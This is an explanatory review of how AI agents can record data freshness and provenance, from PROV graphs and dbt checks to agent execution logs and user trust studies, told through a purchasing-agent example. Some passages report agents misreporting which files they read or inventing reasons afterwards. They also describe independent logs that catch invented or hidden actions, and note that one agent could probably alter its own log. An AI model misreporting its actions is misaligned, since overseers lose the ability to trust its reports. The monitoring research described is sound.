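Even a perfect lookup at 10:00 can't detect changes that happen between then and the buyer's approval of the order. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, divide the age of evidence at the time of action into its age at the decision and the delay between decision and action. If the buyer approves the order at 16:00, the 04:00 stock count has a 37% chance of still holding. A recount at 10:00 would raise that to 61%, the most that any check at that time could achieve. Merimi and colleagues call this limit the freshness ceiling.

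Once an assistant has made a choice using live data, only later information can show whether the data still hold. In one fictional case, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. The choice is right at the time, but at 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district. The restaurant will have no power by dinner. The notice mentions only the substation, so a search for the restaurant's name would miss it.

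The researchers propose a ledger of open decisions. Each entry holds the choice, the deadline for changing it, the evidence, and background facts such as which substation supplies the district. When a decision is made, a model can also write "watch conditions" describing events that would spoil the plan. Software compares each new notice with the entries and forwards it to the decisions it seems to affect. Just before the deadline, the model reads the forwarded notices and keeps or changes its choice.

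The table shows results for 128 fictional decisions, half of which needed to change. A notice is decisive if it makes the original choice wrong.

| Information used to match notices | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Qwen3-235B correct | Ministral 8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notices forwarded | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Decision and its evidence | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
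| The same, plus background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, plus watch conditions instead | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| All notices forwarded | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The figure in the first row is 50% because half of the decisions were designed to go wrong, so it isn't evidence of whether real facts expire at a constant rate. The other rows show that the models changed their choice in at least 90% of cases once a decisive notice arrived, so Claude's remaining errors came largely from notices that never reached it.

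The weaker models made the opposite mistake and abandoned good plans. When they received only notices related to their decision, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B dropped every plan for which the disruption would end before the activity began. Claude kept all of them. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if a supplier announced in November that a new price would apply from January.

Merimi and colleagues used short, fictional notices that were always true. Real news is longer and less reliable, and a supplier may not announce a price change at all.

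### What to report besides a date

Two recent proposals record more than one date or label. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on risk checks on merchants, keeps most of the purchase order's dates separate and adds an expiry date or a condition for the next review. It treats an unknown source date as "a limitation, not a zero-age value".

*EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, records the strength of the evidence for a fact separately from the fact's freshness. If any fact behind an answer is stale, the system does not answer until someone updates that fact. This rule works for code because software can detect when a source file changes. A purchasing agent usually can't detect when a supplier's price changes, so under the same rule it could still answer with an outdated price.

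For the buyer, a useful freshness statement identifies what the date refers to, how often the value usually changes and how the agent knows this. It also says what should prompt a new check. If the agent can't recount the stock or contact the supplier itself, it could write:

> I recommend ordering 400 filter cartridges for about €10,000, after you recount the stock. The stock figure of 150 is from 04:00 today and usually changes twice a day. The $29.00 price is from the supplier's 1 October list, and our records show four price changes in the past two years. The price will need checking again if you order after today or receive a new list.

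Four past changes are too few to support a figure as precise as a 72% chance that the price still holds, so the message doesn't include one.

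## Records of provenance kept outside the model

The purchasing agent can date the $29.00 price to 1 October only if someone stored that date with the price. The buyer also needs a record of what the agent fetched, because agents often misreport which files they read. Ordinary software outside the model can keep both records. Companies and laboratories tracked their data this way before they used agents, and newer systems also record prompts and model calls.

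### The purchase order as a graph

PROV is a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium for describing where something came from. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a price. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or generates entities. In PROV, an agent is any person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an activity. Links between them show, for example, that an activity used an entity or that one entity derives from another.

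The table describes the purchase order in these terms.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Generated | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count of 150 | Counting the cartridges | 30 November, 04:00 | Warehouse staff |
| Supplier's price list | Issuing the list | 1 October | Supplier |
| Database row with $29.00 | Typing in the price, using the list | 5 October | Clerk |
| Exchange rate of $1.16 | Agreeing the daily rates | 27 November, about 14:10 | Central banks |
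| Recommendation | Preparing the order, using the count, the row and the rate | 30 November, 10:01 | Purchasing agent, on behalf of the buyer |

Anyone who follows the links back from the recommendation reaches the database row and then the price list, and so finds both 1 October and 5 October. The manager's review on 16 November would be another activity that used the row. It generated no new price, so it would not make the price look newer.

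PROV also treats each version of a changing thing as a separate entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge is one entity before the trip and another after it. A recount at 16:00 would likewise be a new entity, and the recommendation would still link to the count from 04:00.

Every timestamp in PROV is optional, so a valid graph can contain no dates. PROV also has a link that marks an entity as no longer valid, but someone can add it only after learning that the supplier has issued a new list.

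### Lineage and freshness in data pipelines

Few people would draw such a graph by hand for every table in a company. OpenLineage, an open-source project, standardizes how data tools report lineage automatically, as its project lead, Le Dem, explains in *Extending OpenLineage with Facets*. A program sends a message when it starts or finishes a job. According to OpenLineage's *Object Model*, each message has a timestamp and can list the datasets that the job read and wrote. Other software combines these messages into a graph.

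These timestamps show when a job ran. If a job copies the purchasing database into a reporting table every night, the table has a new timestamp each morning, but the cartridge price in it still dates from October.

A list of inputs and outputs can also suggest links that don't exist. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and writes a separate summary of each. Linking every input to every output would produce four links, although only two are real. The format therefore lets a program specify which inputs feed each output. A developer can work this out from an ordinary program's code, but a language model has no comparable lines of code that connect a particular input document to a particular output sentence.

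Other tools check automatically whether a table is up to date. In dbt, which companies use to organize and transform data, a developer can set one age that triggers a warning and another that triggers an error. dbt Labs' *Add sources to your DAG* uses 12 and 24 hours as an example. The software compares the most recent loading time in the table with the current time. In the sample output, a table updated 32 minutes ago passes and one updated more than two days ago is stale.

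One new row can be enough for a whole table to pass a freshness check. If a company loads 5,000 supplier prices and only one is from this morning, the table looks a few hours old, however old the other prices are. dbt Labs' documentation page *freshness* includes a stricter query that ignores days on which no more than 2,000 records arrived. But another example on the same page uses the current time as the loading time, so the table would always appear new. The second version of dbt also treats a view (a saved query that looks like a table) as "always fresh" unless the developer sets up a separate check. An agent that reported any of these results as the age of a price could mislead the buyer.

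Banks have a formal reason to keep such records. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), known as BCBS 239, sets out how banks should combine and report data about their risks. *How to achieve data quality excellence for BCBS 239 risk data aggregation*, a guide from the data company Collibra, reproduces the fifth principle, which requires up-to-date risk data but sets no single maximum age. How quickly a bank must produce the data depends on how volatile the risk is, how much it matters to the bank, and whether there is a crisis.

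To meet this principle, a bank has to know which data went into a total and how old they were. Data lineage is one of the themes that the Basel Committee drew from recent meetings with supervisors and banks in its newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026). The newsletter is informational and adds no new requirements.

### Adding prompts and model calls

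*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to workflows that include AI agents. Its graph adds prompts, model calls, responses and tool calls, and links them to the other data and programs in the workflow. A developer marks each tool with a line of code, and the software records the inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. A wrapper around the model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings.

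They designed the system around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer builds each layer. A physics model predicts the results of several control options for the next layer, another program scores them, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice informs later ones, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect thousands of layers.

Five example queries show how the graph could help investigate such a mistake. A user can trace a decision back to the first sensor data, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or find every later result that a bad decision affected. If the supplier withdrew its October list, the purchasing company could use the same method to find every order whose agent had received the list, including orders that cited another document. Some of those orders might not have relied on the list, but in a recall, checking a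 few extra orders is better than missing an affected one.

One query, meant to find the reasoning behind a decision, retrieves the model's response. That response is the model's own explanation, and storing it in a graph does not make it more accurate.

PROV-AGENT is open-source software, but its evaluation is only a demonstration. Souza and colleagues ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the planned printing system, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how complete the graph was or how much the recording slowed the workflow.

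### Comparing the agent's account with independent logs

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, March 2026) proposed the Agent Execution Record, which stores two accounts of each task, one from the agent and one from software that watches the agent.

At each step, the agent records why it chose an action, what it learned from the result and how that changed its plan. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates why users can't connect to a database. It first confirms that the network addresses work, then finds that one of the database's servers isn't accepting connections, and changes its plan to focus on that server. Its final record lists the steps that support its diagnosis and the explanations it ruled out.

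Vispute and Kadam want the agent to record its reasons because two runs can have identical tool calls for different reasons. One agent might check the server as part of a routine list, and another because it recognized an error code. But they acknowledge that an agent can invent a plausible reason afterwards, so they also propose three independent logs:

1. A program between the agent and its tools logs every request and response.
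2. The system's command line logs every command before it runs.
3. A background program logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but not alter them. After the task, another program compares them with the agent's account. It looks for actions that appear in only one of the two, and for differences in tool names and inputs. For example, it would detect an agent that reported searching the Montreal region but had searched Ashburn.

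The checking program writes a fidelity score from 0 to 1 into the record. The score has five components, including the shares of invented and hidden actions, but the paper doesn't explain how to weight them. A process with one serious mismatch could still score 0.9, so a buyer would learn more from a specific finding, such as "the log contains no exchange-rate request", than from the score.

Even a perfect score would confirm only what the agent did, not its reasons, the age of the data or the conclusion. For example, an agent that truthfully reported fetching the exchange rate at 10:00 would get full marks even if it didn't mention that the rate was from Friday.

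No fidelity results exist yet, but Vispute and Kadam plan to measure how often the two accounts match and to have experts rate the stated reasons for 50 steps. So far, they have published only a storage estimate for a made-up task with ten steps.

### Record what entered the context

The Agent Execution Record lists the passages that entered the agent's context, not everything the agent could have searched. For the database failure, it gives the identifiers of three retrieved passages and their total length, 2,840 tokens.

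An agent could report "Source: purchasing database" after reading one row out of 5,000, or after searching the database, finding nothing and using a remembered price. A record of the exact row shows whether the agent received the $29.00 figure.

Because developers' software can clear a passage from the context, a complete record also needs to show when that happened. Otherwise, an investigator might assume that the price list was still in the context when the agent wrote the answer.

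The rule also leaves out sources the agent should have opened. If the agent opened an October price list but missed a November one in a shared folder, the record would contain only the October list. A separate list of available but unopened sources would help an auditor, as long as nobody mistook it for a list of sources the agent had read. Even that list would omit a source with no link to the system, like the analyst's note about the Minab school.

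### Observed, inferred and declared

Software that watches an agent can't always tell which action changed which file. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that labels this uncertainty. The assistant records its reasoning in a lab notebook, while the application keeps a separate log of the assistant's actions.

| Label | When the application uses it |
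|---|---|
| Observed | A tool named the file, or the file changed during a command and no neighboring step could have caused the change |
| Inferred | The file changed, but a neighboring step might have caused the change |
| Declared | Only the model claims the link |

The application never upgrades a "declared" link to one of the other labels. In the purchase order, the agent's request for the database row would be labeled "observed". If the row didn't name its source and the agent merely wrote that the price came from the supplier's list, that link would be labeled "declared", and the buyer would know to open the list.

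The application also computes a fingerprint for each file, a short code that changes if the contents change. If someone replaces a figure that the notebook cites, the application flags the citation as outdated. This check only detects changes to the file, so the saved October price list would keep its "current" label even after the supplier raised its prices.

Brueckner and colleagues say that the log doesn't yet record software versions or work on rented cloud computers, and that it misses changes that leave a file's size and modification time the same. They also note that the agent has no tool for writing to the log but can run commands with the researcher's own permissions. Because the log is stored in the project folder, such a command could probably still alter it. Vispute and Kadam's write-protected logs are safer in this respect.

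The only measured results are about the files the assistant delivers. On 20 research tasks, it earned 64.5% of the points for reproducible and traceable work, compared with 38.3% for Biomni Lab and 26.0% for Claude Science. The test did not examine the log or whether its labels were accurate. It used a single AI judge, and the researchers work for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK.

### Citations that return exact passages

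Some AI companies offer citations through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to connect their software to a model. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one such feature. The developer supplies the documents, and the API splits them into small pieces. The model marks the pieces it cites, and the API copies their text from the document and returns it with its location.

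The feature guarantees that each citation points to a real place in a document the developer supplied. Ordinary software copies the quoted text, so the model can't invent a document or misquote a passage. Willison describes this as a form of fact-checking, since users can confirm that the quoted text came from the documents. He adds that developers still have to build most of the retrieval system that finds those documents.

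However, the guarantee covers only the quotation. The model could still write "$27.50" next to an exact quotation that contains "$29.00". It could also cite a real passage that doesn't support the claim, which is the common failure in deep research reports. Anthropic says that in its tests, the feature was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant passages than a model that was asked for citations, but a passage's relevance doesn't show that the model used it.

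Some statements may have no citation. Anthropic recommends that developers who want a source for every value in a form check that each field has both a value and a citation, because the API guarantees neither. The purchasing agent's software could run this check and refuse to display a price without a source.

In Anthropic's example, a citation to a text document contains the quoted text, its position, and the document's number and title, but has no date field. The developer's software would have to store the price list's date separately and look it up by document number, or include the date in the title. Looking it up is safer than asking the model to copy the date into its answer, because the model could copy it incorrectly.

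### What the agent received and what it used

All of these systems can show that the price list reached the agent, but not that the $29.00 in the answer came from the list, because the model could have written the same figure from memory.

PROV separates use from derivation. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV can record that one thing derives from another, but it doesn't specify how to establish this. Software that automatically links an answer to everything in the context would include material that didn't contribute to the answer.

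In February 2026, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues argued in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that logs of searches and tool calls are not enough to audit a research report, because a reader also needs to know which evidence supports each claim and which contradicts it. They propose a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and then to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" link has a strength from 0 to 1.

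They suggest four measures for such a graph:

> Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path to their sources / all claims
>
> Provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
>
> Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all such conflicts
>
> Audit effort = average time an expert needs to check a claim

Suppose the purchase order makes five claims: the stock count, the unit price, the exchange rate, the quantity of 400 and the cost of €10,000. The first three have sources that support them. The quantity and the cost both depend on the target of 550 cartridges, which the agent remembers from an earlier, unrecorded conversation. Coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and soundness is 100%. If the agent had also received a November email quoting $32.00 and not mentioned it, contradiction transparency would be zero. That figure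 would matter most to the buyer, and a list of tool calls would not reveal it.

The paper is a proposal, and its scores come from an illustration, not a test of working agents. The measures also depend on judging whether a source supports a claim. If a model does this, it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the AI judges that check deep research reports.

Even a perfect graph of what supports an answer would not show what influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes support from influence. A false note in an agent's memory can cause a decision without supporting it, and a document can support a decision that the agent would have made anyway. None of the benchmarks cataloged in the survey tests the whole chain from source to output, but the search was not meant to be exhaustive, so such a test may exist.

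Each question about the $29.00 price therefore needs its own evidence.

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent receive the price list? | An independent log of its tool calls |
| Does the list contain $29.00? | An exact quotation from the list |
| Did another source disagree? | A comparison of everything the agent received |
| Did the list influence the answer? | Repeated runs with the list removed or changed |
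| Does the supplier still charge $29.00? | The supplier |

Developers can avoid part of the problem by having ordinary software do the calculation. If the agent gives a cost calculator the identifier of the database row and the calculator fetches the price itself, the log proves that the €10,000 came from that row. If the agent types "29.00" into the calculator instead, the log shows only the number, which might have come from the row or from memory. This works for prices and totals, but not for judgments such as which supplier is more reliable.

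### Cost

Storage is unlikely to be a major expense. Vispute and Kadam estimate that their record takes 25 to 130 kilobytes per task, compared with about 560 kilobytes for a system that saves the agent's full state at every step. At 500 tasks a day, that is at most 24 gigabytes a year instead of about 100. They do not mention the space needed for the independent logs in this estimate.

Setting up the system and reading the records probably costs more. Developers have to connect every tool, and the agent has to write out its reasons at each step. Rasheed and colleagues reply to objections about cost and delay by arguing that manual checking costs far more. They say automated checks of a graph can take milliseconds per claim. That is plausible for finding a missing link, but deciding whether a long document supports a claim usually takes another model call.

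A cheaper option is to keep the basic log for every task and add the detailed checks only where a mistake would be expensive. A company also has to keep the records long enough to have them when it discovers a mistake. By default, Vispute and Kadam's software deletes records after 14 days or once there are more than 50, unless someone marks them to keep. Without that mark, the record of the November order would be gone by January, when the company might discover it had paid too much.

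### Privacy

A complete log can contain patient records, confidential discounts or passwords that someone typed into a command. PROV-AGENT stores full prompts and responses, so a leak could expose more than the agent's final answer would.

PROV allows a record to identify a document without including its text. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, a graph refers to restricted emails only by their web addresses. The purchasing company could do the same with a confidential quotation. A manager with access could then open it, while other readers would see only that it existed. Vispute and Kadam's design also lets a company remove individual fields from the records it keeps.

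Storing a document's fingerprint instead of the document saves space and hides the contents, but an investigator can't recover the document from the fingerprint, so the fingerprint is useful only if someone keeps the original. A fingerprint also does little to hide a short value such as a price, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all likely prices and look for a match.

### Sources with false dates

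A provenance system can accurately record a false date. Suppose the supplier's website automatically prints the current date on every page, including a price page that nobody has updated since October. On 30 November, the agent's tool would return that day's date, the log would store it, and the citation could quote it exactly. Protecting the log against changes would prove only that the agent received this date.

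PROV partly addresses this by letting a record have its own provenance, including who made it and when. The company could store "30 November" as the date the website gave, separately from the times its own software recorded. It could also compare the page with a copy saved in October. If only the date had changed, the buyer would have reason to doubt that anyone had reviewed the prices, although the supplier might have reviewed them and left them unchanged.

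In this case, the agent should not write "price updated today". It could write:

> The supplier's website showed $29.00 at 10:00 today. The page is dated 30 November, but its prices match our October copy, and the supplier has not confirmed them.

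## What readers do with source information

A note that a supplier has not confirmed a price is useful only if it leads the buyer to call the supplier or change the order. Few experiments have measured decisions like these. Most measure how much people say they trust an answer, and more trust is better only when the answer is right.

### Citations can raise trust without a good reason

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Depending on their group, participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some groups got valid links, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

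In a study by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Random citations scored 0.27 points below valid ones, or about 0.13 points above no citations. A rough calculation gives this 0.13-point difference a standard error of 0.1 points, so it could be due to chance, although Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust.

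The researchers found even the valid links by entering each finished answer into a web search and attaching the top results. The links were therefore post-rationalizations by design, not the chatbot's sources, and the extra trust had nothing to do with how the chatbot had produced the answer.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read the same AI-written search summaries with or without reference links. The links increased trust and willingness to share the summary, and it made no difference whether they were valid or invented. The effect was significant for three of the nine questions, including one about inflation, but not for those about vaccines or gun control.

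Both experiments show that links can raise trust, but not how links affect people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because neither compared the two. Links don't always raise trust. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), people rated posts with medical information. The sender's title, such as "Dr.", made a significant difference to a post's credibility, but a link to a scientific source did not.

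The presence of citations is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, at 84.7%, but answered 93.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and answered 85.0% correctly.

### Few people open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a results page included an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, so they may have missed some clicks. Many searches also need no checking, and a buyer about to spend €10,000 has more reason to check the sources.

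People seldom look at sources even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but they moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction with most of the chatbots was still above 4 out of 5. These percentages are imprecise because the study had only 12 students.

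Ding and colleagues' participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. The study counted moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address as checking, so participants may not have read the page. They trusted the answers they checked less than other answers, but they may have checked the ones they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Checking a random citation led to no clear drop in trust in the chatbot's later answers.

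*Seeing to Think?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 372 people wrote essays with a chatbot's help. The way sources were displayed changed how they read, but not the total number of citations in their essays.

It can be sensible for readers to leave some sources unchecked. If calling the supplier has a 10% chance of saving the company €500, the call is worth €50 on average, which easily justifies five minutes of the buyer's time. Opening all eighty links in a supplier comparison is harder to justify, because most of them would not affect the order.

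### Evidence beside the claim

Sources can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources led people to rely less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones. It adds that junk or broken links would presumably not have this benefit.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed kind of source information in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Their chatbot analyzes records of visits to an online shop. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of mobile shoppers from South Africa abandoned their carts. When a user hovers over that figure, a panel shows which visits the chatbot selected and that it subtracted the 36% that reached the checkout from the 67.3% that added an item to the cart.

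The researchers ran two experiments, each with 90 people in three groups of 30. One group saw the chatbot's claims with no explanation, another saw them with computer code and its output, and the third with links to the analysis steps. Participants rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). All ten claims were correct in one experiment, and four of the ten were wrong in the other.

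| Claims | No explanation | Code | Links to analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct claims, no errors in the set | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Six correct claims, mixed with errors | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Four incorrect claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

When every claim was correct, the links raised ratings by 1.62 points (about 1.8 standard deviations) compared with no explanation, and ratings with links and with code did not differ significantly. When claims were incorrect, the links lowered ratings by 3.80 points (about 3.5 standard deviations) compared with no explanation and by 2.20 points (about 1.8 standard deviations) compared with code. People without an explanation couldn't identify the errors and on average rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the right ones.

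These effects are very large, partly because participants only had to believe a warning. The interface marked each wrong claim and the conflicting evidence in red, and the panel was already open. No group saw the red marks without the analysis, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The marks were also always right. A real checker would miss some errors, and people who had come to rely on the marks might accept those errors because they were unmarked.

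The code group is better evidence that seeing the analysis helps, because its members saw no red marks. They still rated the wrong claims 1.60 points lower than people with no explanation did, even though 16 of the 30 had little or no coding experience.

Law and colleagues caution that they measured perceived accuracy, not decisions. A buyer could doubt the $29.00 price and still sign the order because the warehouse needs the cartridges this week.

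### Less trust, but the same behavior

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and behavior. PaperTrail is an interface for asking a chatbot about scientific papers. It splits each answer into claims, matches them with claims and evidence in the papers, and marks any that lack support. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out. For the purchase order, such a list could include a November email quoting $32.00 that the agent hadn't mentioned.

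Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that showed the source passage when they clicked a sentence. Their trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with the simpler interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail. The difference, 0.44 standard deviations, was statistically significant.

To measure behavior, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared each draft with the participant's final text, ignoring common words such as "the":

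> Reliance = 1 − (word changes between draft and final text / words in the longer text)

A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing. The average was 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which is not a significant difference. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text.

Lack of time may be one reason. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable (4.48 compared with 5.05), and some described it as cluttered.

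The reliance score counts changed words rather than corrected errors, which is a serious weakness. Someone who checked the whole draft and found it sound would get the same score as someone who never looked. Changing "$29.00" to "$32.00" would barely affect the score, but it could be the only edit that mattered. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest change in behavior. Both interfaces showed sources, so the study compares two levels of detail and can't show what happens without sources.

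### What happens when people see the age of data

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people decide differently when an AI agent's recommendation includes the age of its data. The closest evidence comes from aviation, where weather radar images reach the cockpit with a delay.

In December 2011, a small plane broke up in a rain shower near Bryan, Texas, killing all five people on board. *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, an article from AOPA, a US pilots' association, reports that investigators found the last three radar images showed weather that was six, seven and almost eight minutes old, though the images were probably labeled one minute old. The label was based on when the image was assembled rather than when the radar observations were made. An agent makes the same mistake when it reports the date it fetched a price as the date of the price.

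The format of the label matters too. In an experiment, 21 participants judged which of two radar images was newer. They were fastest and most accurate when the labels gave the age instead of a clock time. A buyer may likewise find "sixty days old" easier to take in than "1 October". An agent should still give the date as well, because the age will be wrong if someone reads the message on a later day.

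Readers who know the correct age of data still have to work out what it means for their decision. When 30 student pilots had to estimate their distance from a storm using its speed and the delay in the data, the delay made their estimates less accurate. A purchasing agent can do this kind of work for the buyer by explaining how a price change would affect the order.

### When warnings fail

A warning that appears only near a danger should be harder to ignore than one that is always on the screen, but people may still not act on it. Ahlstrom and Racine (2020), in *An Assessment of Time-Based Active Reminders on Weather Related Behavior*, tested 50 private pilots in a flight simulator. As a pilot approached a severe storm, a timer counted down to the point where the plane would be within 20 miles of the storm, the minimum distance that US regulators recommend. Some pilots saw the timer 10 miles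 before that point and others 20 miles before.

The earlier warning made no important difference. Both groups flew closer than recommended, averaging roughly 10 to 17 miles away. Every pilot had the timer, so the study doesn't show whether the timer was better than no warning. In an earlier study by the same research group, pilots agreed with the 20-mile rule but still broke it, and the researchers suspected the pilots had misjudged the distance.

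Warning about some information can also make the rest seem reliable. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes earlier research on news that found an "implied truth effect". When only some false stories carried a warning, people found the unmarked false stories more believable. Labeling some verified stories as true reduced this effect. Similarly, if an agent warns only about the price, a buyer may assume that it has confirmed the stock count.

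Warning readers about everything is no better. Li and Aral also tested colored highlights that marked how confident the AI was in parts of its answer. The highlights lowered trust even when some of them signaled high confidence. Participants who saw them also did less to investigate, clicking less and spending less time on the results.

### Designing a disclosure that helps

A helpful disclosure lets readers see the evidence for a claim where the claim appears. The interview study *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) used several example designs. In one, clicking a citation opens an excerpt from the source. In another, a "Researched" button below the answer opens to show the number of sources and an overview. A buyer checking a price can quickly find "$29.00" in an excerpt, but a count of sources mainly suggests that the agent worked hard.

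It should also make the next step easy and say which inputs need no further check. For the purchase order, the agent could write:

> I recommend calling the supplier before you approve this order for 400 filter cartridges, because the price is sixty days old and a rise of more than 5% would need a manager's approval. The supplier's price list of 1 October 2026 has "Filter cartridge, each: $29.00", and the phone number is on its first page. A recount at 09:50 today found 150 cartridges in stock, and you don't need to check that again if you order this morning.

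This version assumes that warehouse staff have recounted the stock. Without a recount, the last line would give false reassurance.

Nobody has tested this message on buyers. A company could do so by giving some buyers the message and others only the recommendation, using a set of orders in which some prices had changed. It would then count the wrong orders each group caught, the correct orders it delayed, and the minutes it spent. The delays matter because buyers who were led to call about every order would catch every changed price but waste much of their time.
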